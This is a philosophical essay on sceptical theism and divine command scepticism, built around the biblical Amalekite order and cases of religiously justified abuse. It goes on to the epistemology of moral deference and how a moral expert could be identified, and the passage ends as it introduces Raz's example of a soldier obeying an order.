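Almeida and Oppy (2003), in *Sceptical theism and evidential arguments from evil*, argue that the same humility undermines ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose a neighbour could easily save the boy. She has a strong reason to step in and can't think of any reason against it that would outweigh this, so she concludes that there is none and that she ought to help. But this is also a noseeum inference, and if unknown goods might justify God in standing by, they might also justify her in doing so.

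Bergmann and Rea replied in 2005 that the neighbour does not need the inference. She has a strong reason to help, she has found no reason not to, and she has no grounds for thinking she would find one by investigating further before acting. In their view this gives her a duty to help, even though, for all she knows, the boy would grow up to destroy the world.

Almeida and Oppy, in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, agree that doing one's duty can turn out to have disastrous results. But they think the neighbour must at least judge that a disaster is unlikely. They compare her to someone who badly wants to cross a room, will fall to their death if the floorboards are rotten, and refuses to estimate the chance that they are. This person can't rationally decide whether to cross, and the neighbour can't rationally decide what to do if she refuses to estimate how likely it is that the boy's death would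 serve some greater good.

A skeptical theist might answer that unknown goods are as likely to favour helping as standing by, so they cancel out, leaving the neighbour with the reasons she knows. This is sensible, but it also helps the atheist. If unknown reasons cancel out for the neighbour, it is hard to see why they would not cancel out for God, and then the boy's suffering would again be evidence that nothing justified it.

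Daniel Howard-Snyder, another defender of this humility, argues that it does no special damage to morality. If our duties depend on all the consequences of our acts, everyone should doubt what their duties are, because nobody can foresee all the consequences. If they don't, not knowing the consequences doesn't change them. Maitzen, in *Agnosticism, Skeptical Theism, and Moral Obligation*, replies that when people feel they must rescue a child, they assume the rescue will leave that child better off overall. Someone who thought that, for all they could tell, the rescue would do the child more harm than good couldn't make sense of being obliged to attempt it.

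Maitzen supports this with the case of an armed man who knows nothing about modern medicine. He walks into a field hospital and sees a stranger in odd clothes about to cut open his wife, who is lying motionless on a table. It looks like murder, and there is no time to ask. But he has heard of strangely dressed magicians who save dying people by cutting them open, and he doesn't expect to be able to recognise such a rescue if he sees one. Maitzen thinks the man is permitted to attack the surgeon but has no duty to, because he has good reason to doubt his own understanding of what is happening. If skeptical theism puts everyone in this position about good and evil, the neighbour is likewise permitted to save the boy but has no duty to.

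The husband doubts because he has heard of healers who do what this stranger seems to be doing. The neighbour has never heard of torture saving a child. But if she is a skeptical theist, she believes that God would have a good reason for allowing the boy to die. Maitzen adds that many believers expect God to make suffering turn out for the best for the sufferer. These beliefs could give her a doubt like the husband's, but she would need to explain why it doesn't stop her from calling an ambulance after an accident.

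An Israelite soldier who distrusted his own horror in this way would have no duty to protect an Amalekite child from his comrades. He would also have no duty to kill the child unless God's command gave him one, so he would need to know whether God had given that command.

### Relying on God's commands

Bergmann and Rea also answered that God's commands can guide a skeptical theist whose own grasp of good and evil is limited. Believers typically think that God has told people how to behave and that his commands settle what they ought to do. If the neighbour knows that God wants her to protect the boy, she need not work out whether his death would serve a greater good.

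Almeida and Oppy reply that if God could have unknown reasons for permitting the murder of children, he could also have unknown reasons for commanding people to do what they have better reason not to do. A command from God would then be one consideration to weigh against others, and skeptical theists say that people are poor judges of what those other considerations might be.

Maitzen objects that people can't identify, rank or apply God's commands without the moral insight that skeptical theism denies them. To illustrate the problem of identifying commands, he imagines a man who tells his congregation that God has ordered him to stop gambling and give the money to charity, and they approve. If the man said that God had ordered him to slaughter everyone in the next town, they would disbelieve him because the order was immoral, without needing to ask how he had received it. They couldn't dismiss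 the order as out of character for God, since 1 Samuel 15:3 attributes a similar one to him.

Believers also have to decide which commands matter most and which still apply. Leviticus forbids clothes that mix linen and wool, and prescribes death for cursing one's parents. Few believers check their clothes for this mix, and hardly any would kill a child for cursing, because they assume God does not want them to follow these commands. Maitzen agrees, but thinks they are relying on their own idea of what a perfect being would care about.

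A general command is difficult to apply for the same reason. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" does not specify whether someone must use force to stop a man from torturing a child. Even a command to prevent suffering could not require people to prevent vaccinations, so Maitzen argues that it would have to mean preventing a child's suffering unless one has good reason to think the suffering will benefit the child overall. Skeptical theists deny that people can judge this.

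Rea answered Maitzen in the same 2013 collection of essays. He thinks Christians may be able to recognise God's commands by reading scripture carefully and prayerfully, with help from the vast body of commentary on it. If these methods are reliable, believers do not need an independent understanding of everything God might value. Rea argues that Maitzen has not shown that these methods fail. Panchuk describes such methods as carefully developed criteria, and points out that Judaism and Islam have their own traditions of interpretation.

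Rea also imagines Lucy, a Christian whose neighbour abused her as a child. Lucy believes that some good beyond her understanding may justify God in permitting the abuse. Perhaps such a good could even justify God in commanding abuse. But this possibility is not evidence that God ever has commanded it or ever would, so Lucy can go on believing that God forbids it.

This is a good answer for Lucy, because nothing she has read or heard suggests that God told her neighbour to abuse her. Someone who reads 1 Samuel, however, finds the order to kill the Amalekites in a book that her tradition regards as inspired. The source test, which reassures Lucy, gives this reader evidence that the order is genuine. Commentators may tell her that the order applied only to Saul's time, but that would not show that God didn't give it.

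### Mary's objection to her parents

Panchuk considers cases in which people already have some reason to believe that God has commanded something cruel. She agrees that humility does not give anyone a new reason to believe this, but argues that it removes a defeater for the belief.

Panchuk argues that if people cannot tell what goods might require God to permit an evil, they also cannot tell what goods might require him to command one. A toddler who doesn't know why her mother lets the doctor hurt her also doesn't know why her mother tells her to keep still. She concludes that a skeptical theist should accept what she calls divine command skepticism, the view that, with a few exceptions, nobody is justified in thinking that God probably lacks a good enough reason to issue a particular command.

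Some philosophers would object that commanding an evil is worse than permitting it and therefore needs a stronger reason. Panchuk grants the difference for the sake of argument. But whether God may give a command would still depend partly on what obeying it would achieve or prevent, and skeptical theists say people are badly placed to judge this.

Her main example is a woman called Mary, who has written about growing up in a religious family where the parents severely abused their children. Mary's mother believed that God was on her side, and used the law in Deuteronomy 21 about stoning a rebellious son to show what her children deserved. Panchuk notes that the Jewish community has not interpreted or applied the passage this way.

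Unlike Lucy, Mary had what looked like evidence that God approved, namely the passage and her parents' word. A child in her position might reply that a God who loved her could not want her parents to treat her like this, so they must have misunderstood the passage, or God never gave that law. Panchuk thinks any child should be able to reason this way. But a consistent skeptical theist would have to say that Mary was in no position to know what reasons God might have.

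Mary could still have made other objections. Panchuk accepts that a skeptical theist can tell the parents they might have misread the passage, and can look for historical or textual evidence against their interpretation. But a child is unlikely to know of any such evidence, and Panchuk wants to be able to tell the parents they should have known better without going to a seminary.

Mary might also simply see that no loving God could want this, as people see that cruelty is wrong, rather than infer it from her failure to find a reason. Panchuk acknowledges in a note that some theories of justification allow this. But an atheist who accepts such a theory could claim to see just as directly that nothing could justify God in letting the boy in Michigan die. A skeptical theist who accepts Mary's insight would have to explain what is wrong with the atheist's.

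Panchuk argues that the loss would also affect believers who try to keep their moral opinions out of their reading of the Bible. Ephesians tells wives to submit to their husbands "in everything". The pastor Timothy Keller denies that this requires a wife to go along with a husband who physically abuses her, while the pastor John Piper has said that she should perhaps endure being hit for one night. Keller can cite Acts, which tells Christians to obey God rather than men, and Piper can cite 1 Peter, which praises patience under harsh masters. Panchuk thinks their moral intuitions determine which passage they give priority. If skeptical theism rules out relying on such intuitions, Keller loses a reason for preferring his interpretation to Piper's.

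### Stump's defence of the Amalek story

In *The problem of evil and the history of peoples*, Stump (2011) describes a possible world very similar to ours, in which there is evil and the central claims of Christianity are true. She argues that the story of God's order to kill the Amalekites could be literally true in that world, which goes further than suggesting that God might have had an unknown reason for the order.

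In Stump's story, which Morriston quotes at length and criticises, God is slowly forming the Israelites into a just and loving people who can be united with him. He has them destroy the Amalekites to impress on them how important his judgements are. The Israelites soon fall back into the practices he condemned in other nations, but such failures can teach a people what will not make them good. God has a separate plan for the Amalekites, who may have been getting steadily worse as a nation.

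Morriston replies that the Bible already gives a reason for the order: to punish the Amalekites for what their ancestors did. He therefore sees a bad reason for it, as well as no good one. He also points out that if the Israelites had to learn from the experience of savage warfare, they were already getting plenty of it without God's orders. And a divine command to kill children would not protect them from the moral damage of doing it, just as a divine command to jump from a tenth-floor window would not protect them from the fall.

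These objections make Stump's story hard to believe, but she meant to show only that it is possible. Normally this would not be enough to answer the content test, which requires only that a good God would be unlikely to give such an order. Similarly, a jury can convict a burglar even though someone could have planted his fingerprints. But a reader who accepts divine command skepticism can't say that God was unlikely to have a good reason. Even a far-fetched story may then be enough to stop that reader from rejecting the order.

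Stump worries that if readers reject a passage because it offends their moral intuitions, the Bible can no longer correct those intuitions, though she does not want anyone to start approving of genocide. Morriston thinks that moral intuitions can also correct the Bible, and gives examples of biblical writers who disagree with earlier ones. Ezekiel 18, for instance, rejects the punishment of children for their parents' sins. Morriston also remarks that Stump herself relies on moral intuitions when she works so hard to find an acceptable interpretation.

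Morriston distinguishes evils God permits from commands attributed to him. Nobody can reasonably deny that the Holocaust happened, so those who believe in a perfectly good God have to suppose that he had a reason to permit it. But they can deny that God ordered the killing of the Amalekites, since the only evidence that he did is some sentences in ancient texts. Someone might object that God would not let such a serious mistake into the Bible. Skeptical theists can hardly press this objection, because on their view he could have had an unknown reason for that too.

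To show where the appeal to unknown reasons could lead, Morriston imagines that the governor of Texas announces that God has told him to kill every member of a polygamous sect. An admirer argues that the sect may be more dangerous than anyone can see, and that God knows best. Morriston is sure that no real skeptical theist would say this. William Alston, whom Almeida and Oppy name as a skeptical theist, once wrote that if he reported that God wanted him to kill all phenomenologists, a school of philosophers, other Christians would take it as a sure sign that his experience was not genuine. Alston was therefore willing to use a content test, and the dispute is about whether a skeptical theist can justify one.

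A believer may reply that the Bible has far more authority than a governor. That would give her a reason to start out more confident in Samuel's report than in the governor's, but it would not entitle her to ignore what Samuel reported. Morriston says he has yet to see an argument for trusting these passages that is as convincing as the thought that a morally perfect God would be extremely unlikely to command genocide.

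### Prohibitions without exceptions

Panchuk allows that a skeptical theist can still reject two kinds of command. One is a command that contradicts itself, such as an order both to do something and not to do it. The other is a command to do something absolutely wrong, meaning wrong no matter what good it achieves or evil it prevents. A pacifist who believes all killing is absolutely wrong can deny that God ordered Saul to kill the Amalekites, because no unknown benefit could make the killing right. Someone who believes only that it is always wrong to kill an infant on purpose can do the same.

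This exception fits Bergmann's claims, which are about goods and evils, not duties. A person could admit to knowing little about what an act might lead to and still be sure that they must not do it. Maitzen gives this some support when he argues that claiming such ignorance about duties would be less plausible, at least on Kant's view that people can discover their duties by reason alone.

However, an absolute rule helps only if people can tell when it applies. Panchuk notes that whether hurting a child counts as abuse often depends on the effects, as it does with a vaccination. Whether an act counts as an injustice can depend on the reasons for it, so a reader who believes that God would never command an injustice can't use that belief against the Amalek story without first judging God's reasons. A rule against killing infants is clearer, because whether an act kills an infant doesn't depend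 on its further effects. But the philosopher Richard Swinburne, whom Morriston quotes, argues that God gives life and therefore has the right to take it and to assign the task to others. On this view, the rule has an exception for killings that God orders, so the reader must still ask whether God ordered this one.

People who believe that enough good could justify almost anything cannot use the exception. Someone who thinks it would be right to kill one innocent person to save a million others has to consider whether the deaths of the Amalekites might have prevented something worse. And someone who does believe in an absolute rule may be wrong about it. Panchuk leaves open whether someone this humble about morality would trust their moral commitments over their reasons for thinking that a command was genuine.

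### Whether God might deceive people

Skeptical theism may also make it harder to trust a message that really does come from God. Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that if people's failure to find a reason for an evil doesn't show that there is none, they can't conclude that God has no reason to lie to them either. According to *Erik Wielenberg’s argument re sceptical theism defended and developed*, this means that what seems to be a divine revelation could be a divine lie, for all anyone knows. Maitzen notes that deception can be good, as when someone misleads a murderer about where his victim is hiding. He adds that God might be deceiving people even when God seems to be explaining his reasons.

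If this is right, it also creates a problem for those who accept the order to kill the Amalekites. God might have spoken to Samuel without wanting Saul to carry out the order, perhaps expecting him to object. God likewise commanded Abraham to sacrifice Isaac without intending him to complete the sacrifice.

Rea replies with the example of a cancer patient whose doctor, whom she does not know well, tells her that her chances are very good if she keeps up with her treatment. The patient realises that the doctor might have some reason to deceive her, because optimism may help people survive, and she has no idea how likely this is. Rea thinks the patient is still justified in believing the doctor, since she has no evidence of a lie. Almost everyone has some reason to lie, however weak, and if this were enough to undermine trust, people could hardly ever believe what anyone told them.

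Rea's example shows that the mere possibility of a reason to lie does not make trust unreasonable. But the patient presumably knows that doctors seldom lie to patients about their chances. She would have less reason to trust her doctor if she had no idea how often a doctor's reasons for lying outweighed the reasons for honesty.

Skeptical theists could instead look for another reason to believe that God is good and therefore honest. According to *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013), Bergmann accepts that his view prevents people from inferring God's goodness from the order in nature or the joy in people's lives, but thinks they might come to know of it in another way. Revelation is an obvious candidate, but it can't provide that knowledge by itself, because the question is whether to trust revelation.

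If Rea is right that people may keep trusting a speaker who might have a reason to lie, they should also be able to keep their moral beliefs even though there might be reasons for cruelty. A reader of 1 Samuel could then still believe that a loving God would not order the killing of infants, even though God might have had a reason to, and the test of content would survive. But an atheist could likewise still believe that no good God would have let the boy in Michigan die. Rea needs to explain why unknown goods undermine the atheist's belief but not the reader's.

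### How much humility the content test can survive

A reader can admit that God may have reasons she does not understand and still treat the horror of a command as evidence that God did not give it. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 90 per cent sure a particular command in the Bible is from God before she knows what it orders, and that 1 in 20 commands falsely attributed to God order the killing of children. She then learns that this command orders the killing of children. How much this should change her confidence depends on how often she would expect a genuine command to do the same.

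| Share of genuine commands that she would expect to order the killing of children | Her credence that this command is genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | About 8% |
| 1 in 200 | About 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% |
| No estimate | Anywhere from 0 to more than 99% |

In the first row, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the command is genuine. Orders to kill children are 100 times rarer among genuine commands than among false ones, so the odds fall to 9 to 100. She thinks only that God would very rarely give such an order, not that he never would, and she doesn't claim to know all his reasons.

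In the third row, she thinks that such orders are as common among genuine commands as among false ones. Their content is then no evidence of where they came from, so she has to rely entirely on the source. In the last row, she takes humility to mean that she can't estimate how often God would have a good enough reason. She then can't use the command's content as evidence against its being genuine, though she doesn't have to believe that it is. She would have the same difficulty with the governor of Texas, though she might still doubt him for other reasons.

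The humility in the first row is also too weak to defeat the argument from evil. If the reader can judge that God would rarely have a good enough reason to order the killing of children, an atheist can ask why she can't also judge that he would rarely have a good enough reason to permit it. She might answer that God would need a stronger reason to order a killing than to permit one, because the order would make people kill who might otherwise have refused. This is plausible, and it would let her reject Samuel's report without denying that God exists. But it relies on a judgement about how likely God is to have certain reasons, so she could no longer tell the atheist that such judgements are beyond her.

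## The friend who says eating meat is permissible: can a moral expert be identified?

Luc asks a friend who is good at geography where the city of Tartu is. She says it is in Estonia, and he believes her. John asks Stephanie, whom he thinks wiser than himself, whether it is wrong to eat meat. She says it is permissible, and he believes this only because she said so. Few people would object to what Luc does, but many find John's behaviour suspicious, even if they agree with Stephanie. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses these cases to ask what the difference is.

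Suppose that John thought eating meat was wrong until he asked his friend Stephanie, who told him it is permissible. He has then followed the fallibility argument and replaced his moral judgement with that of someone he thinks errs less often. Stephanie gives no orders, so any authority she has is theoretical. John knows who she is and can ask her what she means, but it is hard for him to find out whether she is a better judge of right and wrong than he is.

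### Pure moral deference

People often rely on others in moral decisions without seeming odd. John may believe he should give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and ask a friend who works for a non-profit which one that is. He defers to her about a fact and draws the moral conclusion himself. He may also ask a colleague to suggest a grade for a paper by Kevin, a student who has disrupted his class all semester. John knows he should grade the paper on its merits, but worries that his irritation will make him too harsh.

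In pure moral deference, the adviser knows no more about the relevant facts than the person who asks, and is no less biased, tired or drunk. For example, John slaps Alonzo for misinterpreting his question at a colloquium, and John's only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible in this situation.

Real cases are often mixed, because people defer about facts as well as morals. If Stephanie has visited farms and slaughterhouses and John has not, he may be relying on what she knows about how the animals live and die. His deference is pure only if he knows all this too and still takes her word on whether it makes eating them wrong. The trainee social worker's deference is also mixed. Her supervisor will have learned over thirty years in the job how elderly clients react to bad news, but that experience is weaker evidence that the supervisor knows what a client has a right to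 be told.

### The puzzle for moral realists

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts, and that they do not depend on what anyone believes or prefers. Sarah McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that realists have trouble explaining the contrast between Luc and John. The argument has three premises:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
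2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Pure moral deference is suspicious.

Together these imply that moral realism is false. If morality were a matter of taste, Stephanie would have no fact to report to John, which would explain why he should not simply take her word. But if there are moral facts, and some are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them, as with geography. McGrath does not claim to have refuted realism. She suggests that people want to understand why an act is right as well as to know that it is, and that deference does not give them this understanding.

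Part of the explanation may be that people distrust deference on any controversial question. It also seems odd to rely entirely on a friend's word that capital punishment deters crime, or that God exists. But controversy cannot be the whole explanation, because it would seem even odder to believe only on a friend's word that torturing babies is wrong.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes a different solution, using Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic peers as people who know the relevant evidence equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Pure deference, by definition, excludes cases where Stephanie knows the facts better or thinks more clearly than John, so the two are peers. Nobody should entirely abandon their own opinion for a peer's on any subject. At most they should meet halfway or suspend judgement.

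This answers McGrath's puzzle by removing the expert from the example. The paper allows that moral experts may exist in other cases, but John would still need a way to recognise one.

### The credentials problem

Someone who knows no meteorology can check a forecaster by comparing a month of forecasts with the weather. To check Stephanie the same way, John would need a list of correct moral answers, and he could compile one only by using the judgement he hopes she will correct. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Kant saw a version of it when he wrote that people must compare even Jesus with their own idea of moral perfection.

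McGrath had argued in a 2008 paper that to recognise an expert, people need an independent check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy". A dispute about probability shows how useful such a check can be. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show with a car behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. Vos Savant said that the contestant should then switch to the remaining door. Mathematics professors wrote to tell her she was wrong. The controversy subsided only after she published the combined results of about 1,000 school experiments. These showed that she was right, but no such experiment could settle whether eating meat is permissible.

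McGrath's argument also threatens John's confidence in his own opinion. Cosker-Rowland (2019) sets out the argument in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*. Suppose you think a train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that you are, you do not know when the train leaves. McGrath thinks that people are in this position on controversial moral questions such as abortion, the death penalty and eating meat, so their opinions on these questions are not knowledge. People can still know that the external world exists, because nearly everyone agrees that it does, and they can know that humans evolved, because the experts agree. But nobody can identify the experts on abortion, though McGrath grants that they may exist and that we may even be among them.

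Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that this demand for an independent check rules out too much. Some pastors think the earth is less than 10,000 years old and say God planted the fossils that make it look older. Since they dispute what the fossils show, the fossils may not count as an uncontroversial check on who the experts are. Cosker-Rowland replies that the pastors' theory requires a supernatural deceiver and the biologists' theory does not, and that even the pastors seem to accept that simpler theories are better, other things being equal. This reply defends our knowledge of the earth's age, but John cannot use the same reply to decide whether eating meat is wrong.

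Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, responds to Dien Ho's more hopeful comparison with science. Ho pointed out that physicists are still experts even though two of their main theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, are incompatible. Cholbi answers that scientists with different theories can agree on what they observe. The nearest equivalent in ethics is a judgement about a particular case, but people consult moral experts because they are unsure about these judgements, so those who need an expert cannot fully check the expert's answer.

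Cholbi concludes that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and use it to support her advice. Hearing Stephanie's theory might help John follow her reasoning, but he would still not know whether to trust her. If she defends eating meat by appealing to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, he has to decide whether utilitarianism is true.

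### What John can find out about Stephanie

John may still be able to collect some evidence. According to *Epistemic Problems of Moral Testimony*, people can identify someone who has moral knowledge they lack if they have a "theory of error", meaning some idea of why that person is better placed to know moral truths. John could look for this in his friend's past advice, her reasoning, her biases and other people's opinions.

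#### Advice that he later came to agree with

John may remember rejecting Stephanie's advice and later seeing that she was right. His later judgement is still a moral judgement, but he has reason to trust it more than his first reaction. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, points out that when people face a hard moral decision, they gather facts, think about similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to others. They do this because they expect to become better judges of the question. Afterwards, they can often see what was wrong with their first reaction.

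However, this record compares Stephanie with John's later self, who also makes mistakes. Suppose his later self answers 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and Stephanie agrees with him on 90. She has answered only 75 correctly if he is right in all ten disagreements, but 95 if she is. John therefore cannot tell, even from such close agreement, whether she is a better or worse judge than he has become. The agreement is even weaker evidence if he came round to her opinions because he admires her.

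Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, suggests checking people on easy cases. Anyone who understands kindness knows that helping an old lady across the street is kind. So John can notice that Stephanie does such things more reliably than he does, and infer that she is also a better judge of what kindness requires in less obvious cases. This check is uncontroversial and does not require John to be an expert.

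Sreenivasan limits the method to particular virtues and leaves open whether anyone can identify experts on what is right overall. A person can be kind without being a good judge of justice, or of what to do when kindness and justice conflict. Stephanie's kindness to her neighbours would give John a reason to ask her how to comfort a grieving friend, but it would not show that she had correctly judged how much a pig's suffering matters.

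#### Skill in reasoning

Lohmar argues that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person on moral questions. Following Peter Singer, Lohmar notes that they are better at evaluating arguments, understand moral concepts more clearly, know more about moral theories and spend more time thinking about moral questions. They also face objections from colleagues who have also spent time thinking about them.

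This shows that they are less likely to make certain mistakes, such as overlooking an important consideration. But someone can reason carefully from a false starting point. David Killoren argues that many defenders of slavery had consistent views and knew the same facts as its opponents. McGrath adds that philosophers have not come to agree on the controversial questions, and that the best moral training might be a childhood with virtuous people who seldom examine arguments for their views.

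Being better than average may also not be enough. Lohmar imagines a society so biased that most people's moral judgements are much less accurate than a coin toss. Someone there who was only slightly worse than a coin toss would be far more reliable than her neighbours, but nobody should follow her advice. Lohmar thinks that people are in fact somewhat better than chance on moral questions. This is plausible, but John cannot check it independently.

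#### Freedom from bias

If Stephanie owned a cattle ranch, John would have a reason to discount her opinion about meat. McGrath accepts that opponents of slavery could use this kind of evidence against its defenders, because they had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had distorted the defenders' judgement. People can use such evidence without first settling the moral question, since financial interests distort judgement on other subjects too.

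If John finds that someone is biased, he has a reason to trust them less, but a person with no apparent bias can still be wrong. He should also look for biases of his own. If he misses bacon, he may have gone to Stephanie because he suspected she would say eating meat is permissible, like the person in Sartre's example who chooses a priest already knowing roughly what advice he will give.

#### Agreement among independent judges

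John could also ask several people. Suppose five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 32 per cent of the time. The majority is more reliable than a single adviser only if the advisers are better than chance, so John must already know that they are.

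Independence is also hard to establish. Five members of the same church may have learned their opinion from the same sermon, and if they did, their agreement is little better evidence than the preacher's word alone.

Hospitals face the same difficulty when they employ ethicists to advise on patient care. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that these advisers can be experts, but that a central obstacle is developing feedback that would show how good they are. A surgeon usually learns whether the patient recovered, but an ethicist who advises a family to stop treatment may never learn whether that advice was right.

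### Sherman on trusting one's own view

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, argues that it would be a mistake to give everyone's moral opinions the same weight as one's own, as John might if he cannot tell who the experts are. In a 2014 Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans said that cloning humans was wrong. Sherman tentatively thinks nothing is inherently wrong with it, but would have to become highly confident of the opposite if everyone's opinion counted equally. Counting everyone in the world might also require seriously doubting that women should be treated as equals.

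Sherman replies that people can have reasons to suspect their opponents of error even if they cannot identify experts. The reason must not simply be that the opponents have reached the wrong conclusion, and Sherman proposes three conditions for using it in a moral debate:

1. Most people who have considered the matter agree that it gives one side an advantage in judging the question.
2. The opponents would probably have to agree too if they thought about it.
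3. There is a plausible explanation of why they have not noticed that they lack this advantage.

People who refuse to consider that they might be wrong will not discover their mistakes. Most people see this fault in their opponents, but someone whose religion forbids doubt may not recognise it in himself. Sherman thinks opponents of same-sex marriage and of equality for women are more likely to have this fault, though he admits he has no hard evidence.

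He also admits he may have faults he has not noticed. He therefore treats his explanation of the disagreement as a hypothesis, and says that until he has tested it, he should be less confident than if nobody important disagreed. He might vote to legalise assisted suicide in Massachusetts, where people could learn from the results, but would be much more hesitant about a constitutional right to it throughout the United States.

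Under Sherman's conditions, John can resist the third step of the fallibility argument, that the error is more probably his own. If he knows that Stephanie has never seriously considered the case against eating meat, he has a reason to trust his judgement over hers on this question. But people are good at finding faults in those who disagree with them. Nguyen holds that disagreement with a trustworthy person remains a reason for doubt even if one rechecks both sides' arguments and still finds one's own more convincing.

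### Objections to deferring even to a better judge

Suppose John does find good evidence that Stephanie is the better judge. Alison Hills argues that he still has strong reasons not to defer to her, because he would not understand why eating meat is permissible. Hills also thinks that an act has less moral worth if the person doing it does not understand why it is right.

Sreenivasan answers with an example. A poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. His host has a tiny flat and a baby, and could offer him the floor, pay for a hotel, or ask a friend with a larger home to put him up. The host does not know whether generosity requires paying for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity. She says the friend's couch is perfectly good. He cannot see why, but he accepts her answer.

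If the host cannot understand the reasons, his only alternatives to deferring are to guess or do nothing, and neither would give him any understanding. The value of understanding is therefore no reason for him to reject Gina's advice. If he could work out the answer, it might be a fault not to try, but he would commit the same fault by guessing. Sreenivasan concludes that the deference itself is not objectionable.

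We also have to weigh Hills's objection against the duty David Enoch describes to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, since other people may be harmed if we rely on our own judgement. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, reports that Enoch thinks the need to get the answer right can outweigh any reasons against deferring when the stakes are high, as when judging whether a war is just. Enoch suggests that deference makes us uncomfortable because we expect people to respond emotionally to what makes an act wrong, as well as to judge correctly that it is wrong.

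Paulina Sliwa denies that moral deference is a special problem. Something is wrong with a person who needs to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong, but her problem is ignorance, much like that of an adult who has to ask what two plus two makes. Sliwa thinks relying on someone's word about controversial questions is problematic in any subject. Fileva wonders which moral questions this leaves for deference. Gina's advice is a good answer, because whether to pay for a hotel is neither obvious nor publicly controversial, and the same is true of much ordinary moral advice.

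Fileva defends a moderate objection to deference. People may let a friend calculate a restaurant tip to save themselves the trouble, but they expect one another at least to try to answer moral questions for themselves first. The lack of understanding that comes with deference cannot fully explain this expectation, because people accept moral intuitions they cannot explain, as long as the intuitions are their own. Fileva's explanation is that a community is more likely to find moral truths, and to notice when its leaders are wrong, if everyone contributes their own judgement. Deference also makes agreement less valuable. If all of Stephanie's friends defer to her, John will get only her opinion even if he asks ten of them.

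None of these philosophers has to hold that deference is always wrong or always harmless. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, argues only that moral deference is regrettable in some way, which other considerations may outweigh. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that another person's word can justify a moral belief in the same way that it can justify any other belief. Both could be right, since a moral belief can be well justified by someone's word even if relying on that word is not the ideal way to hold it.

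The debate was still open in 2025, and philosophers continued to cite the disagreement among ethicists who have the same information and the claim that people deserve less credit for acting on someone else's moral judgement. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, argue that there is more than one kind of moral expert. Some accounts describe a person with superior moral knowledge, others a person skilled at acting well, and others a combination of the two. If they are right, John should check for the kind of expertise his question requires. A man who always treats his own family well may be a good example to follow but a poor judge of a law on assisted suicide.

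### A warning and a licence

Deferring to someone who says an act is wrong differs from deferring to someone who says it is permissible. The following illustration uses invented figures.

Suppose that John eats meat and is 90 per cent sure that it is permissible, but Stephanie tells him it is wrong. Suppose also that a neighbour invites him to enter his dog in a dogfight, and he is 90 per cent sure that this would be gravely wrong, but Stephanie tells him it is permissible. Her advice is a warning in the first case and a licence in the second. John would give up little by abstaining in either case, since he could eat something else or stay at home.

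Suppose also that Stephanie correctly classifies 80 per cent of wrong acts and 80 per cent of permissible acts, and that doing something wrong would be four times as bad as abstaining from it needlessly. John should then abstain whenever his credence that the act is wrong is above 20 per cent.

| | Warning about eating meat | Licence for the dogfight |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the act is wrong before Stephanie speaks | 10% | 90% |
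| Credence that the act is wrong afterwards | About 31% | About 69% |
| What John should do | Abstain | Abstain |
| Reliability she would need to change what he should do | Just over 69% | Just over 97% |

John trusts Stephanie equally in both cases, and her word changes his credence by the same amount. After the warning, he still thinks that eating meat is probably permissible, but the risk of doing wrong is now high enough that abstaining is worthwhile. After the licence, he is less sure that the dogfight is wrong, but the risk is still far too high for him to take part. The figure of four is probably too low for the dogfight. If wrongly taking part would be 99 times as bad as needlessly staying at home, Stephanie would have to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time before John should follow her advice.

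This difference depends on abstaining requiring little sacrifice. A herder whose children have little else to eat cannot give up meat as easily as John can. A pastor who tells a woman that it is wrong to leave a violent husband is also giving a warning, but following it could get her killed. John also needs some evidence that the person who warns him judges moral questions better than chance. Otherwise he would have to give up anything that any stranger disapproved of.

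When John first asked Stephanie about meat, he thought eating it was wrong, and she told him it was permissible. Her answer allowed him to do something he had avoided, which may be part of the reason his deference seems more troubling than Luc's. If Stephanie is wrong, John will start paying for the slaughter of animals he had been right to spare, whereas Luc will only have a false belief about a city if his friend is wrong about Tartu. If John had been eating meat and stopped merely because Stephanie told him it was wrong, he would have understood the reasons no better, but if she was mistaken, he would only have missed some meals he enjoyed.

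## The arbitrator and the commandeered van: Raz on obeying a better judge

Stephanie could tell John that eating meat was permissible, but she couldn't order him to eat it. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used a military order to show how obeying differs from taking advice. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), a soldier called Jeremy is ordered to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges him to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy grants that the friend may be right, but says this doesn't matter, because it is not a subordinate's job to decide what is best. He would refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but he thinks this order is an ordinary one.

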